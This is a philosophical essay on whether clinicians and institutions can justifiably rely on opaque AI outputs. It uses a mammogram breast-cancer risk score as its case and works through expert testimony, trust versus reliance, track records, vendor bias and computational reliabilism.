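# Trusting AI outputs without understanding the model: practical reliance and scientific understanding

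## What does it mean to rely on an AI output without understanding the model?

An AI system is opaque to a person who cannot follow the steps it takes from input to output. Many systems now in use are opaque even to the people who built them, yet doctors, banks and mathematicians act on the systems' outputs. Philosophers disagree about whether that is reasonable. Some hold that a person should understand at least roughly how a system works before relying on it, while others hold that testing, checking and professional responsibility can be enough.

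Clairity Breast is a good test case. The program takes the four standard X-ray views of a screening mammogram and returns one number, the percentage chance that the woman will be diagnosed with breast cancer within five years. The US medical device regulator authorised it in May 2025 under the name Allix5 (FDA, 2025), and the first clinical patient was reported to have received a score in February 2026 (ITN, 2026). Radiologists cannot check the number by examining the X-rays more closely. In a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Tops Density in Predicting Breast Cancer Risk* (RSNA, 2025), the radiologist Constance Lehman said the program detects changes in breast tissue "that the human eye can't see".

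### Four questions about one score

Suppose a clinician opens the record of a 55-year-old patient and finds a score of 2.9%. Guidelines typically recommend extra screening once the five-year risk passes a threshold such as 1.7% or 3.0%, so the number bears on what she does next. She can ask four different things about it:

1. Is this output correct?
2. What facts about the patient make it correct?
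3. How did the model compute it?
4. How often is the system right in cases like this?

Whether or not the patient develops cancer within five years, the outcome would not show that 2.9% was wrong. FDA's decision summary, in the copy that Innolitics publishes, defines the score as the expected proportion of women with similar "AI-identified" features who will develop the disease or receive a diagnosis. The score is therefore correct or incorrect about a group, and we can check it by seeing how many women in such groups develop cancer or are diagnosed with it.

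The maker's main study compared predicted risk with observed cancer rates for 77,511 past exams, which the investigators sorted into ten groups by score. In the seventh group, the average prediction was 2.91%, and the observed cancer rate, adjusted for incomplete follow-up, was 3.20%. Chance could account for the difference. A clinician can understand this comparison knowing nothing about the network that made the predictions, but she should interpret it carefully because the predicted rate is just below the 3.0% threshold and the observed rate is just above it.

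She also has to decide what counts as a case like this. In the highest-scoring group, the average prediction was 9.05% and the observed rate was 9.19%. When the investigators left out women whose cancer was found within about three months of a positive reading of the same mammogram, the prediction fell to 8.65% and the observed rate to 5.73%. The same software's record in the top group therefore looks excellent or rather poor depending on which women she counts as similar.

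Other outputs allow a direct check. If a program returns 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can multiply them and be certain, without knowing how the program found them. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives the example of software that classifies skin lesions, whose results physicians can often verify even though they cannot reconstruct how the software reached them. A biopsy can provide that check. Conversely, an engineer could print out every multiplication behind the 2.9% and still not know whether women with that score get cancer at that rate.

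The remaining facts are about the patient. Something in her tissue presumably makes the estimate good or bad, and Lehman's remark about invisible changes leaves open what it is. Pathologists might one day find it with a microscope, without examining the network's inner workings.

### Why having the numbers is not understanding them

A trained model consists of code and a very large set of numbers called weights. In each layer, the code multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums to the next layer. The weights usually start out random. During training, a program runs old mammograms through the network, compares each output with what happened to the woman, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developers of Clairity Breast used 365,916 exams according to the summary published by Innolitics, or 421,499 mammograms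 according to RSNA. Nobody writes a rule for which tissue patterns raise the risk.

If a model calculated a woman's breast cancer risk as one weight times her age plus another times her breast density, each weight would apply to a named quantity, and a doctor could question it. In a deep network, most weights multiply quantities that are already mixtures of many earlier ones, and nobody has named these mixtures. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* contrasts neural networks with ordinary phone or computer software, which an expert can examine as a whole to find out what it is doing and why. The same expert could troubleshoot a neural network's code but could not interpret its weights or the billions of calculations that use them.

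Mirai, another network that estimates five-year risk from the same four views, has a public architecture, training process and source code (AJMC, 2026). Outsiders can study all of these, but publication has not given them mechanistic understanding, which means knowing which internal computations cause an output well enough to predict the effect of changing them.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) traces the philosophical idea of opacity to Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, which seems right, because people fail to follow a system for different reasons. Durán and Jongsma adopt Jenna Burrell's list of these reasons: a company or state keeps the workings secret, the person lacks technical training, or the scale and character of machine learning make the system too hard for even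 experts to follow. Disclosure removes the secrecy and education helps with the lack of training, but neither does much about scale.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when it has too many connections for a competent person to examine. It is opaque in principle when training has set part of the program and nobody knows which parts came from human choices and which from patterns in the data. "In principle" may be too strong, because researchers who study model internals are trying to recover some of that information.

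Each person involved with the mammogram score lacks different knowledge. The patient may not know what a five-year risk is, or which group of women the percentage describes. Her clinician knows both, as well as the family history, but sees only a number in the record because the software has no interface of its own. The FDA required a technical description of the algorithm, a description of the test data, results for subgroups of women and a plan for monitoring performance after sale, but its list of requirements doesn't include an explanation of why the network gives a particular mammogram a particular score. The developers have all the network's weights but cannot interpret them, and they know less about this patient than her clinician does.

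How much a person needs to understand a model depends on their job. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) describes a bank's risk-assessment program. To operate it properly, a teller has to know to enter dates of birth with the year first, but doesn't need to know which variables turn inputs into outputs. The engineers who maintain the program do, because they have to find and alter those variables. The paper acknowledges that some commentators think opacity doesn't keep anyone except a system's creators from doing their work.

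### Reliance, trust and two levels of grounds

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will perform as expected. Most philosophers use "trust" to mean something more than this. Dormandy (2020), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on trust and knowledge, distinguishes expecting *that* someone will do a thing from expecting it *of* them. The standard illustration is Immanuel Kant, whose walks were supposedly so regular that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. They relied on him, but they would have had no reason to feel betrayed if he had overslept, because he had made no commitment to them.

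On this view, a clinician can rely on risk software but not, strictly speaking, trust it, because the software cannot betray her as the company behind it could, for instance by hiding a bad test result. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* therefore takes up the idea of indirect trust, in which trusting medical AI means trusting the people who develop and regulate it.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen instead describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, and *Caveat usor* (2023) applies this account to AI systems. On this account, a clinician who has stopped comparing the scores with anything else she knows does trust the software. Her trust may be unwise, since FDA lists "overreliance on device output" among the device's risks. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* rejects the separation between reliance and trust. It treats trust as a measure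 of how efficient an appropriate reliance is, for example how little monitoring it takes, so wherever there is reliance there is some trust. The disagreement is partly about words, but a person can rely on a system while checking it constantly, and it is useful to be able to describe that without calling it trust.

A person can have two kinds of grounds for relying on an AI output. She reaches the pragmatic level of trust when her grounds are good enough to act on the output, whether or not she knows how the system produced it. She reaches the epistemic level when she accepts the output because she understands how and why the model produced it.

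The labels "epistemic" and "pragmatic" are awkward, because "epistemic" means to do with knowledge, and a track record, such as a comparison of predicted with observed cancer rates, is also evidence. Durán and Jongsma put reliability on the epistemic side. They hold that it justifies a physician in believing a result, and that it is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. Ganapini (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, a commentary that borrows their title, distinguishes "doxastic" trust, which is believing an output, from "pragmatic" trust, which is treating it as a sufficient reason for a decision. She suggests that pragmatic trust may need the stricter standard, so the pragmatic level is not necessarily less demanding than the epistemic one. The two levels differ in where their grounds come from. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, draws a similar line between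 justification internal to an algorithm, which depends on exhibiting its mechanisms, and external justification, which depends on its reliability.

### Accepting a claim and believing it

The philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman make the contrast between belief and acceptance more exact. For Cohen, belief is roughly a disposition to feel that something is true when one attends to it. Acceptance means using a proposition as a premise in practical deliberation and action, according to the classic characterisation that Soter repeats in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*. Bratman argued in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992) that it can be reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, and even to accept what one does not believe. He denied that this is mere supposition or pretence.

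If the patient's score were 9%, a clinician who had read the device's labelling would not have to believe it, because the labelling warns that scores above 5% may significantly overestimate the risk. She could still accept that the risk is above 3% when deciding whether to offer an extra scan, since even the lower observed rate in the top group was 5.73%. But she might well refuse to take 9% as a premise when deciding whether to prescribe a preventive drug with side effects.

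Believing an AI output does not determine how someone acts on it, either. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some physicians give antibiotics at once, while others wait for symptoms because the drugs also do harm. Both groups can believe the prediction, and both put safety first.

In that 2021 paper, reliability justified *believing* a result. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) instead hold that a person is justified in *accepting* an output as adequate for a task if and only if the process behind it is reliable for that task. Reliability then gives defeasible reasons (ones that further evidence can overturn) for using the output in action and further deliberation. The newer wording fits the clinician better because she has to decide about a scan, and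 she can do that without a settled belief about the patient.

### The argument in premises

The case for relying on opaque systems can now take a form that is open to testing.

1. A person can have evidence that an output is correct, or that a system is usually correct in cases of a certain kind, without knowing how the model computes its outputs.
2. When such evidence is strong enough for the stakes, covers the case at hand and meets no contrary evidence, it justifies accepting the output as a premise for a particular action.
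3. For some AI systems and some uses, checking, testing and certification supply evidence of that strength.
4. In those uses, professionals and institutions can meet the remaining conditions of responsible action, such as weighing a patient's values and answering for mistakes, without understanding the model's internals.

Conclusion: in those uses, people can be justified in acting on an AI output without understanding how the model produced it.

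Premise 1 looks secure. The mammogram study and the multiplication are both instances of it, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* grants that people can establish trust in a method without understanding how it works. The paper adds that trust is easier to establish when a model is transparent, because understanding the model lets people evaluate the conditions under which its inferences are reliable. Understanding is therefore still valuable, which is compatible with the conclusion that it is not always required.

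The clause in premise 2 about covering the case at hand is important because a model can have a good overall record but too little evidence for some patients. Only 1,738 of the exams in the Clairity study came from women with breast implants, too few to show whether the score works for them, and the labelling has to warn of this.

The argument includes premise 4 because reliable results do not by themselves make an action right. Durán and Jongsma think physicians can supply the missing justification, and point out that physicians are already accountable for how they use MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this compelling but still see reasons for fear, the first being that a justified belief does not by itself justify acting on it.

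Premises 2 and 3 are harder to defend when the person using the system has her own view. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this the reconciliation problem: it is unclear how users should combine their own judgement with an output whose basis they cannot see. On this account, a record of reliability resolves the problem only where the system is demonstrably better or worse than human experts, which is rare and hard to establish. The mammogram score partly avoids the problem if radiologists really cannot make their own estimate from the image. But suppose the software returns 1% for a woman whose mother and sister both had breast cancer. Her family history then conflicts with the score, and the clinician cannot check how the software reached it.

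## When is it reasonable to rely on an expert whose reasons one cannot follow?

Suppose the clinician refers the woman whose mother and sister had breast cancer to a specialist in inherited cancers. The specialist may reach a conclusion that neither the clinician nor the patient can check, and both would normally be right to accept it. People depend on experts like this all the time, but relying on an opaque AI system is only partly comparable. The argument for relying on human experts shows where the comparison fails.

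### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts from beliefs of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, for which he has never gathered the evidence. He could do so for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to do it for all of them. He argues that they can still be rational:

1. An expert, A, has carried out the inquiry needed to have evidence for some claim.
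2. A layperson, B, has not, but has good reasons to think that A has.
3. So B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim.
4. That gives B a good reason to believe it too.

The last step is the controversial one. Hardwig applies it even when B has not done the research, might never be able to do it, can't judge the merits of A's evidence and may not even understand it. He still thinks B's belief is rational, because otherwise a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

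Hardwig also thinks B should usually defer to A. B can raise objections, but only someone with A's training can tell whether they are good. B can ask other experts about A, but B then depends on those experts too. Hardwig allows exceptions where B has reason to think A is biased or lying. Where experts disagree, B may have to suspend judgement.

Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. One group of 40 physicists and technicians then spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. The experimenters could not have revised the theory, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither could have built the equipment. Hardwig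 concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

More surprisingly, he also claims that B's good reasons are not evidence for what A believes. In his view, the case against smoking gets no stronger when a layperson finds out that doctors have studied it. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, disagrees and argues that B's good reason to think that A has good reasons is itself evidence, for B, that the claim is true. *Evidence of Expert's Evidence Is Evidence* (2015) uses probability theory to reach a similar conclusion. This seems right, because evidence makes it reasonable to be more confident of a claim, and a patient who hears a diagnosis from a competent doctor should become more confident of it.

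Hardwig's main argument holds despite the objection. He anticipated it in a footnote, where he says that most of his paper needs only the point that B's reasons depend on A's. If A's study turns out to be worthless, B has no reasons left. B's opinion also doesn't count as evidence in addition to A's data.

Hardwig also requires the chain to end with someone who has the evidence, which is a problem for AI. A radiologist who calls a lump suspicious has reasons to do with that lump, but nobody has reasons of that kind for giving a particular mammogram a score of 2.9%. The investigators have their comparison of predicted and observed cancer rates, which is evidence about the scores in general. So a patient can use Hardwig's argument to justify relying on the investigators. To put the program itself in A's place, she would have to assume that a good record can stand in for reasons, as reliabilists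 do, since they think a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

A specialist can also respond to objections. If the clinician mentions the mother and sister, the specialist can reconsider or explain why the family history doesn't change the conclusion. A clinician using the breast program has nobody to ask whether the score already reflects what the family history would suggest.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

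Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought trust in experts need not be as blind as Hardwig had made it look. He asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and suggested five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A person deciding whether to rely on an AI system can look for all five, but some are weaker evidence than they would be for a human expert.

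A novice usually can't judge an expert's arguments directly, because the premises belong to a field she doesn't know. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while a rival has no reply, and Goldman takes this as a fallible sign of superior expertise. Quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign, since people can be polished without being right. They are weaker still with AI. A language model can produce a fluent case for either side of most questions within seconds, and the breast program gives no arguments.

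Agreement needs more care, and Goldman uses probability to explain why. Let H be a claim such as "this scan shows a tumour", and let X and Y stand for two experts' each asserting it. Their joint assertion supports H in proportion to

[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]

The left-hand bracket measures the support from the first expert, X, alone, which is how much more likely X is to assert H if it is true than if it is false. The right-hand bracket measures what the other expert, Y, adds. If Y is a blind follower who repeats whatever X says, both probabilities in that bracket are 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman points out that Y also adds nothing whenever Y is as likely to agree with X's mistakes as with X's correct answers, even if Y doesn't always agree.

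An invented example shows how much it matters whether two models make their errors independently. Suppose a model flags 80% of scans with a tumour and 20% of scans without one, and a doctor initially thinks a tumour is as likely as not. If the model flags the scan, her probability of a tumour rises to 80%. If a second, equally accurate model makes its errors independently and also flags the scan, her probability rises to 94%. But if the second model flags 95% of the tumours the first one correctly flags and 85% of the first one's false alarms, the two results together raise her probability only to 82%.

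Shared training data could produce this pattern. If two companies use the same collection of scans, and the people who labelled it mistook a certain harmless shadow for a tumour, both models may learn the mistake. One can check by running both on cases with known answers and counting how often they are wrong together. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes deciding autonomously from having a different perspective. Two models that run on separate computers and never exchange results might count as autonomous but still have much the same perspective.

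In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects Goldman's principle that agreement between experts never counts as evidence unless they are independent. There seem to be exceptions to the principle. Ten hospitals that use the same program do not provide ten separate opinions about a mammogram, but if each hospital tested the program against rival products before buying it, their choice is evidence in the program's favour.

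A doctor's credentials are usually evidence of more than having passed some exams. Goldman suggests that people trained by proven experts probably have comparable knowledge and methods, so a patient can expect a licensed doctor to cope with questions that the examiners never asked. This inference is much weaker for AI. A model can pass a medical exam after learning in a quite different way, so the examiners can't assume that it has the other abilities that people who pass usually have. An official authorisation is also narrower than a medical licence. If a regulator authorises a program to estimate five-year risk, that authorisation is not a credential for finding existing tumours.

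To illustrate how interests can bias research, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have been backing better drugs, but the gap is large enough that a reader should check who funded a study. The breast program itself gains nothing from a high score, but a novice should look into the interests of the people who chose its training data, designed its studies and sell it.

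Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about whether to trust an expert. A novice can assess some of them without being an expert, because some expert claims become easy to check with time. In 2000 only specialists could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Track records are easier to establish for AI systems, because investigators can run a program on tens of thousands of old cases with known outcomes, which would be impossible with a doctor.

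Individual successes are much weaker evidence. Leefmann and Lesle, in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony without Epistemic Trust*, object that a patient's recovery doesn't show that the diagnosis was right, since the doctor may have guessed or the patient may have recovered anyway. A clinician's impression that some software has "worked well" has the same weakness. A five-year prediction also takes five years to check, and by then the company may have replaced the version that made it.

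### When the expert is selling something

Hardwig treats bias as an exception, though often an important one. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, thinks it is closer to the normal case. He considers situations where both sides know which of them is the expert, and where the expert's interests differ enough from the layperson's to give some reason for doubt. Patients and doctors can be in this position, and so can a hospital and a company that wants to sell it an AI system. Guerrero argues that the layperson then isn't justified in simply taking the expert's word and has to investigate the source first.

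He separates four questions that a layperson might ask about an expert: whether this person is an expert, whether they are more expert than a rival, whether they are sincere, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. A hospital could come away with a false impression even if a vendor's engineers are excellent and its staff may be sincere. For instance, a salesperson could truthfully quote the close match between predicted and observed cancer rates in the breast program's highest-scoring group but leave out the less flattering comparison for the same group.

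Guerrero doubts most of the usual remedies. Disclosing a conflict of interest does little when the buyer already knows about it, and every competing vendor has the same conflict. Track records are often patchy, and experts try to manage what the public sees of them. Credentials can mislead because some industries have set up institutions and "peer-reviewed" journals to support their preferred claims.

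Guerrero has more hope for arrangements that give the expert a stake in being right. One of his examples is the Chinese airline officials who had to make sure their company's computers would survive the start of the year 2000, and who were in the air on one of its planes at midnight. A hospital could ask for something milder, such as a contract under which the vendor repays its fees if cancer rates are far from those predicted. This only works if the hospital can observe the outcome, and the choice of measure matters. He notes that tying executives' pay to share prices can lead them to commit fraud. Similarly, paying a vendor for every cancer its software caught would give it a reason to make the software flag more women, including many healthy ones.

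Guerrero also proposes a public database of experts, run by a neutral body, that would record their credentials, their successes and any evidence of dishonesty. A similar database for AI products could list every test of each version, including those with results unfavorable to the vendor. He admits that it would be hard to fund such a body without corrupting it.

### Can people trust an AI system?

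It is odd to ask whether a risk score is sincere, since the program that produces it presumably has no beliefs. Many philosophers think this sort of difference from a human expert means that people can rely on software but can't trust it.

Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes several accounts of trust that suggest this. Annette Baier thought that trusting someone involves attributing goodwill to them. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient can trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any goodwill. For Karen Jones, a trustworthy person treats being counted on to do something as a reason to do it. Katherine Hawley held that trusting people means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it. The breast program has no goodwill and has made no commitment. A chatbot can produce the words of a promise, but the words alone probably don't amount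 to a commitment.

Sanford Goldberg suggests something like the indirect trust described earlier. When a phone fails, he says, its owner feels betrayed by the company. Nguyen replies that the makers may no longer understand or control what they have made, and gives machine learning as one example. He adds that a person can trust an object without trusting its manufacturer, or the reverse. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know what has happened to it since it left the factory, and she can't learn that from the manufacturer's good intentions.

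Nguyen uses "trust" for an unquestioning attitude that combines a disposition to accept immediately that a thing will do its job with a disposition to deflect questions about that acceptance. A beginner halfway up a climbing wall already relies on the rope but keeps worrying about it. One trainer, Arno Ilgner, has beginners jump off repeatedly until falling bores them, and by then they have begun to trust the rope. People can certainly trust AI systems in this sense, and many probably do. Nguyen presents this as one form of trust alongside the kind that involves goodwill or commitment, so one can accept his account without thinking that software cares about its users.

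The unquestioning attitude does not itself justify reliance, though. A person can adopt it after years of good evidence or for no reason at all, and either way they will make fewer of the checks that would reveal a failure. Nguyen thinks people are gullible if they stop questioning new technology too readily. He warns that a system such as Google Search can change after people have stopped questioning it, without their noticing.

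Hawley also describes a neutral state she calls non-trust, which Nguyen interprets as being open to questioning without actively looking for problems. That seems a better attitude to a risk score than either trust or distrust. The clinician doesn't have to investigate every result, but she should question a score of 1% for a woman with that family history.

### From the patient to the developer

The people around software can make commitments even if the software can't. Nguyen points out that relying on one expert means relying on others too. A patient who relies on her doctor also relies on the researchers whose work the doctor has read, their statisticians and the engineers who built their instruments, and she usually doesn't know how far this chain extends. With the breast program, the chain runs from the patient through her clinician, the hospital and the regulator to the developer. Each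 party bears some responsibility for a mistake, however courts divide the blame.

The patient knows her own history and which outcomes she fears most, but she may know nothing about the software, so she depends on the clinician to tell her what the score means. The clinician is responsible to her for that advice and would fail her by, for example, reporting a score of 9% without passing on the labelling's warning about scores that high.

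The clinician knows the patient and can read the product's labelling, but she probably can't tell whether the program works well on the hospital's own X-ray machines. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that people who serve as experts should evaluate the evidence for themselves, even if laypeople don't have to. A clinician can do that with a family history but not with the network's calculations. It seems fair to hold her responsible for using the score within its stated limits and for noticing when it conflicts with other evidence, but not for a hidden flaw that nobody had told her about. The danger is that she assumes the hospital has tested the program locally, while the hospital assumes she will catch the program's mistakes.

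The hospital is well placed to do that testing because it knows its equipment and patients, and in time it will know which patients developed cancer. It chose the software, so it should answer for that choice and for continuing to use it. If its managers treat the regulator's authorisation as proof that the software works in their own clinics, they are relying on the regulator for something it may never have examined.

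Most of what the regulator's staff know about the algorithm and the test results comes from the developer. The staff are responsible for setting a sensible standard and judging whether the evidence meets it. They can still misjudge through no fault of their own if a developer withholds an unfavourable study.

The developer knows the most about the model. Its staff chose the training data and saw the failures during testing. They are responsible for the design and for reporting the results honestly, including the bad ones. But if the clinician brought them her question about the 1% score, they could run more tests and recheck the data, but couldn't give her the kind of explanation she could expect from a specialist.

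Goldman's point about followers also applies when all five parties accept a score. If the hospital bought the program because the regulator had authorised it, the clinician uses it because the hospital bought it, and the patient accepts the score because the clinician does, their agreement may add nothing to the evidence the developer submitted. A hospital that compares the scores with its own patients' outcomes does add evidence, because the comparison could have shown that the program was wrong.

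## Can a record of success justify reliance when nobody knows why a system works?

By comparing a program's scores with patients' later diagnoses, a hospital may learn that the program works but not why. Doctors have long prescribed some drugs with the same gap in their knowledge. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that this is often reasonable, and that insisting on explanations can harm patients.

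### London's argument from medicine

Critics of opaque medical AI often expect a program to defend its recommendations by citing medical principles, as a human consultant can. London thinks this expectation suits structural engineering better than medicine. Engineers know what loads a bridge must bear and how its materials behave, so they can explain why a beam has to be a certain thickness. Doctors know much less about the causes they deal with. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

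London compares these doctors with the people Aristotle called empirics, who have experience but no theory. An empiric knows that eating chicken is good for health, while a pure theorist knows that lean meat is good for health but may not know which meats are lean. A real science of medicine would include both kinds of knowledge, but Aristotle thought that someone who has to act with only one is better off with the empiric's.

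Theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but a series of clinical trials showed they were wrong. Doctors also had a plausible theory for giving women with end-stage breast cancer high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants, and that treatment harmed patients too. London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, carefully testing results matters more than explaining them.

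He applies this to AI, pointing out that a less accurate model misses more disease or sends more healthy people for tests. He writes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show a benefit that makes up for this. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, use the same phrase to argue against him, as described below.

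London doesn't think high accuracy on old data is enough to justify relying on a program. He wants hospitals to use a program only for the tasks on which investigators have tested it. The tests should cover several data sets, and trials should compare the program with ordinary care on outcomes that matter to patients. Auditing should continue after the hospital starts using the program.

The history of mastectomy shows that a plausible explanation cannot replace testing. That history is weaker evidence that an explanation adds nothing once the tests are done. The surgeons' theory was about cancer, whereas an interpretable model (one whose workings a person can read) gives its users information about the model itself. Users may draw the wrong conclusions about patients from the model's weights, but they know what the weights are. The surgeons' mistake is therefore an argument against accepting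 a model because its reasoning looks sensible, but less of one against reading a model as well as testing it.

### How far does the comparison with drugs go?

In a randomised drug trial, chance decides which patients get the drug, so if one group does better, the drug is probably the cause. Studies of AI often measure only accuracy. The breast program's predictions match observed cancer rates, for example, but that doesn't show that women do better when their doctors see the score. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher Thomas Grote, who warns that better diagnosis doesn't by itself imply better outcomes for patients. London could agree, since his own standard includes trials of outcomes. Many AI systems, however, don't yet have the trial evidence that would justify comparing them with aspirin.

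Aspirin is also the same molecule it was a century ago, while a company may update its software several times a year. Suppose version 1 of a program classifies 940 of 1,000 test scans correctly and version 2 classifies 950 correctly. The new version might have corrected 30 old mistakes and made 20 new ones. If those 20 scans all came from women with breast implants, the update would be worse for them even though the total had improved. The developer can't learn this from the old version's record, so they have to test the new version too.

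A developer can avoid this problem by freezing the model. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, make a similar point about computer simulations, which researchers change constantly but eventually stabilise. All copies of a frozen model are identical, which nobody can guarantee of pills. But the model's accuracy can still fall if its inputs change. Drugs have a milder version of this problem, since patients in clinics are often older or sicker than those in trials, and doctors have to judge whether the trial results apply to them. It is milder because human biology changes slowly, while a hospital can change a model's inputs within a week by replacing its X-ray machines.

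Failures can also be harder to notice. Someone with a headache usually knows within hours whether aspirin has helped, but nobody can check a five-year risk score that quickly.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that the drug comparison is a strong argument against banning opaque systems altogether, but they add that it doesn't settle whether interpretable systems have advantages that should make doctors prefer them. That seems right. If two drugs worked equally well, most doctors would probably choose the one they understood, if only because they could better predict when it might fail.

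### Reliabilism and computational reliabilism

London's argument fits well with reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. He called a process reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs, so a reliable process can still fail occasionally. He used the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, but a good cup from an unreliable machine may be luck.

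The simplest form of reliabilism doesn't require a person to have evidence that the process is reliable, which is hard to accept in a hospital. Suppose a clinician picks a diagnostic program at random from the internet and it happens to be very reliable. Simple reliabilism implies that the beliefs she forms from its output about her patients' scans are justified, but she has still been reckless.

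Durán and Formanek try to avoid this result with what they call computational reliabilism. On their account, researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results without following its steps, provided the simulation is reliable. But if researchers claim that a method for checking the simulation is reliable, they need reasons for saying so. This starts a chain, because the reasons depend on further methods that might themselves be unreliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where it ends. They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

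1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
2. Robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result.
3. The history of successes and failures with the techniques that went into the program.
4. Expert knowledge, including experts' judgements about which assumptions are reasonable and what range of results to expect.

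They consider verification and validation stronger evidence than expert opinion, but they give no way to measure how much stronger. With a neural network, most of the evidence probably has to come from validation. Engineers can verify that the software carries out the network's calculations correctly, but there is usually no accepted equation for breast cancer risk to compare with what the network has learned.

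Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. The two models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the regional model predicted that 5–10% more of the population would fall ill. This is evidence that the timing didn't depend on how either model represented people. But the investigators gave both models the same starting conditions, so the agreement couldn't reveal a mistake in those conditions. Goldman's point about experts who share their errors applies to simulations as well.

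Durán and Jongsma apply computational reliabilism to medicine, for example to an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They particularly emphasize expert knowledge and propose transparency as an additional indicator. At one point they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency. Their argument seems to need only the weaker claim that looking inside a system can add to the evidence.

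Durán has since sorted the indicators into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates and the handling of data. The second is how well the developers have built scientific knowledge into the system, and the third is whether the relevant community accepts the results after debate and attempts to replicate them. He also stresses that reliability is a tendency to give correct outputs across a suitable range of cases, not just a count of past successes.

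Durán argues that a system needs more than good technical performance to be reliable. In 2016, for example, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photos to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from their faces. It was right about 95% of the time, but Durán denies that this made it reliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any accepted research on crime.

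His verdict seems right, but the reason is less clear. One possibility is that the network would have done much worse on other people's photos, an objection any reliabilist could make. But suppose it had stayed 95% accurate everywhere. Durán would presumably still object that it didn't fit what is known about crime, and then he would be asking for more than a record of success. London's examples are a reason to be careful here, since radical mastectomy fitted accepted theory very well. Perhaps people should use background theory mainly to decide how hard to test a system. A program that is supposed to detect criminality in a face needs far more testing than one that looks for tumours in an X-ray, and even a very good record wouldn't justify treating someone as a criminal because of their face.

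### Which cases belong in the record?

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, is an example of what Durán calls local reliability. By his account, it was successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best judgement. The local doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but a hospital in Copenhagen would still have learned little from the American record alone about how well the system would work there.

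The generality problem, the main objection to reliabilism, applies here. In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Kampa defines it as the problem of identifying which type of process is relevant to whether a belief is justified. The process behind any single output belongs to many types, and each type can have a different success rate.

Suppose a program reads 9,000 scans from one machine with 97% accuracy and 1,000 scans from another with 70% accuracy. It gets 8,730 of the first group right and 700 of the second, for an overall accuracy of 94.3%. A vendor could honestly advertise that figure, even though it isn't the program's accuracy on either machine. For a patient scanned on the second machine, the relevant figure is 70%. A hospital that takes half its scans on each machine should expect 83.5% accuracy from the same program.

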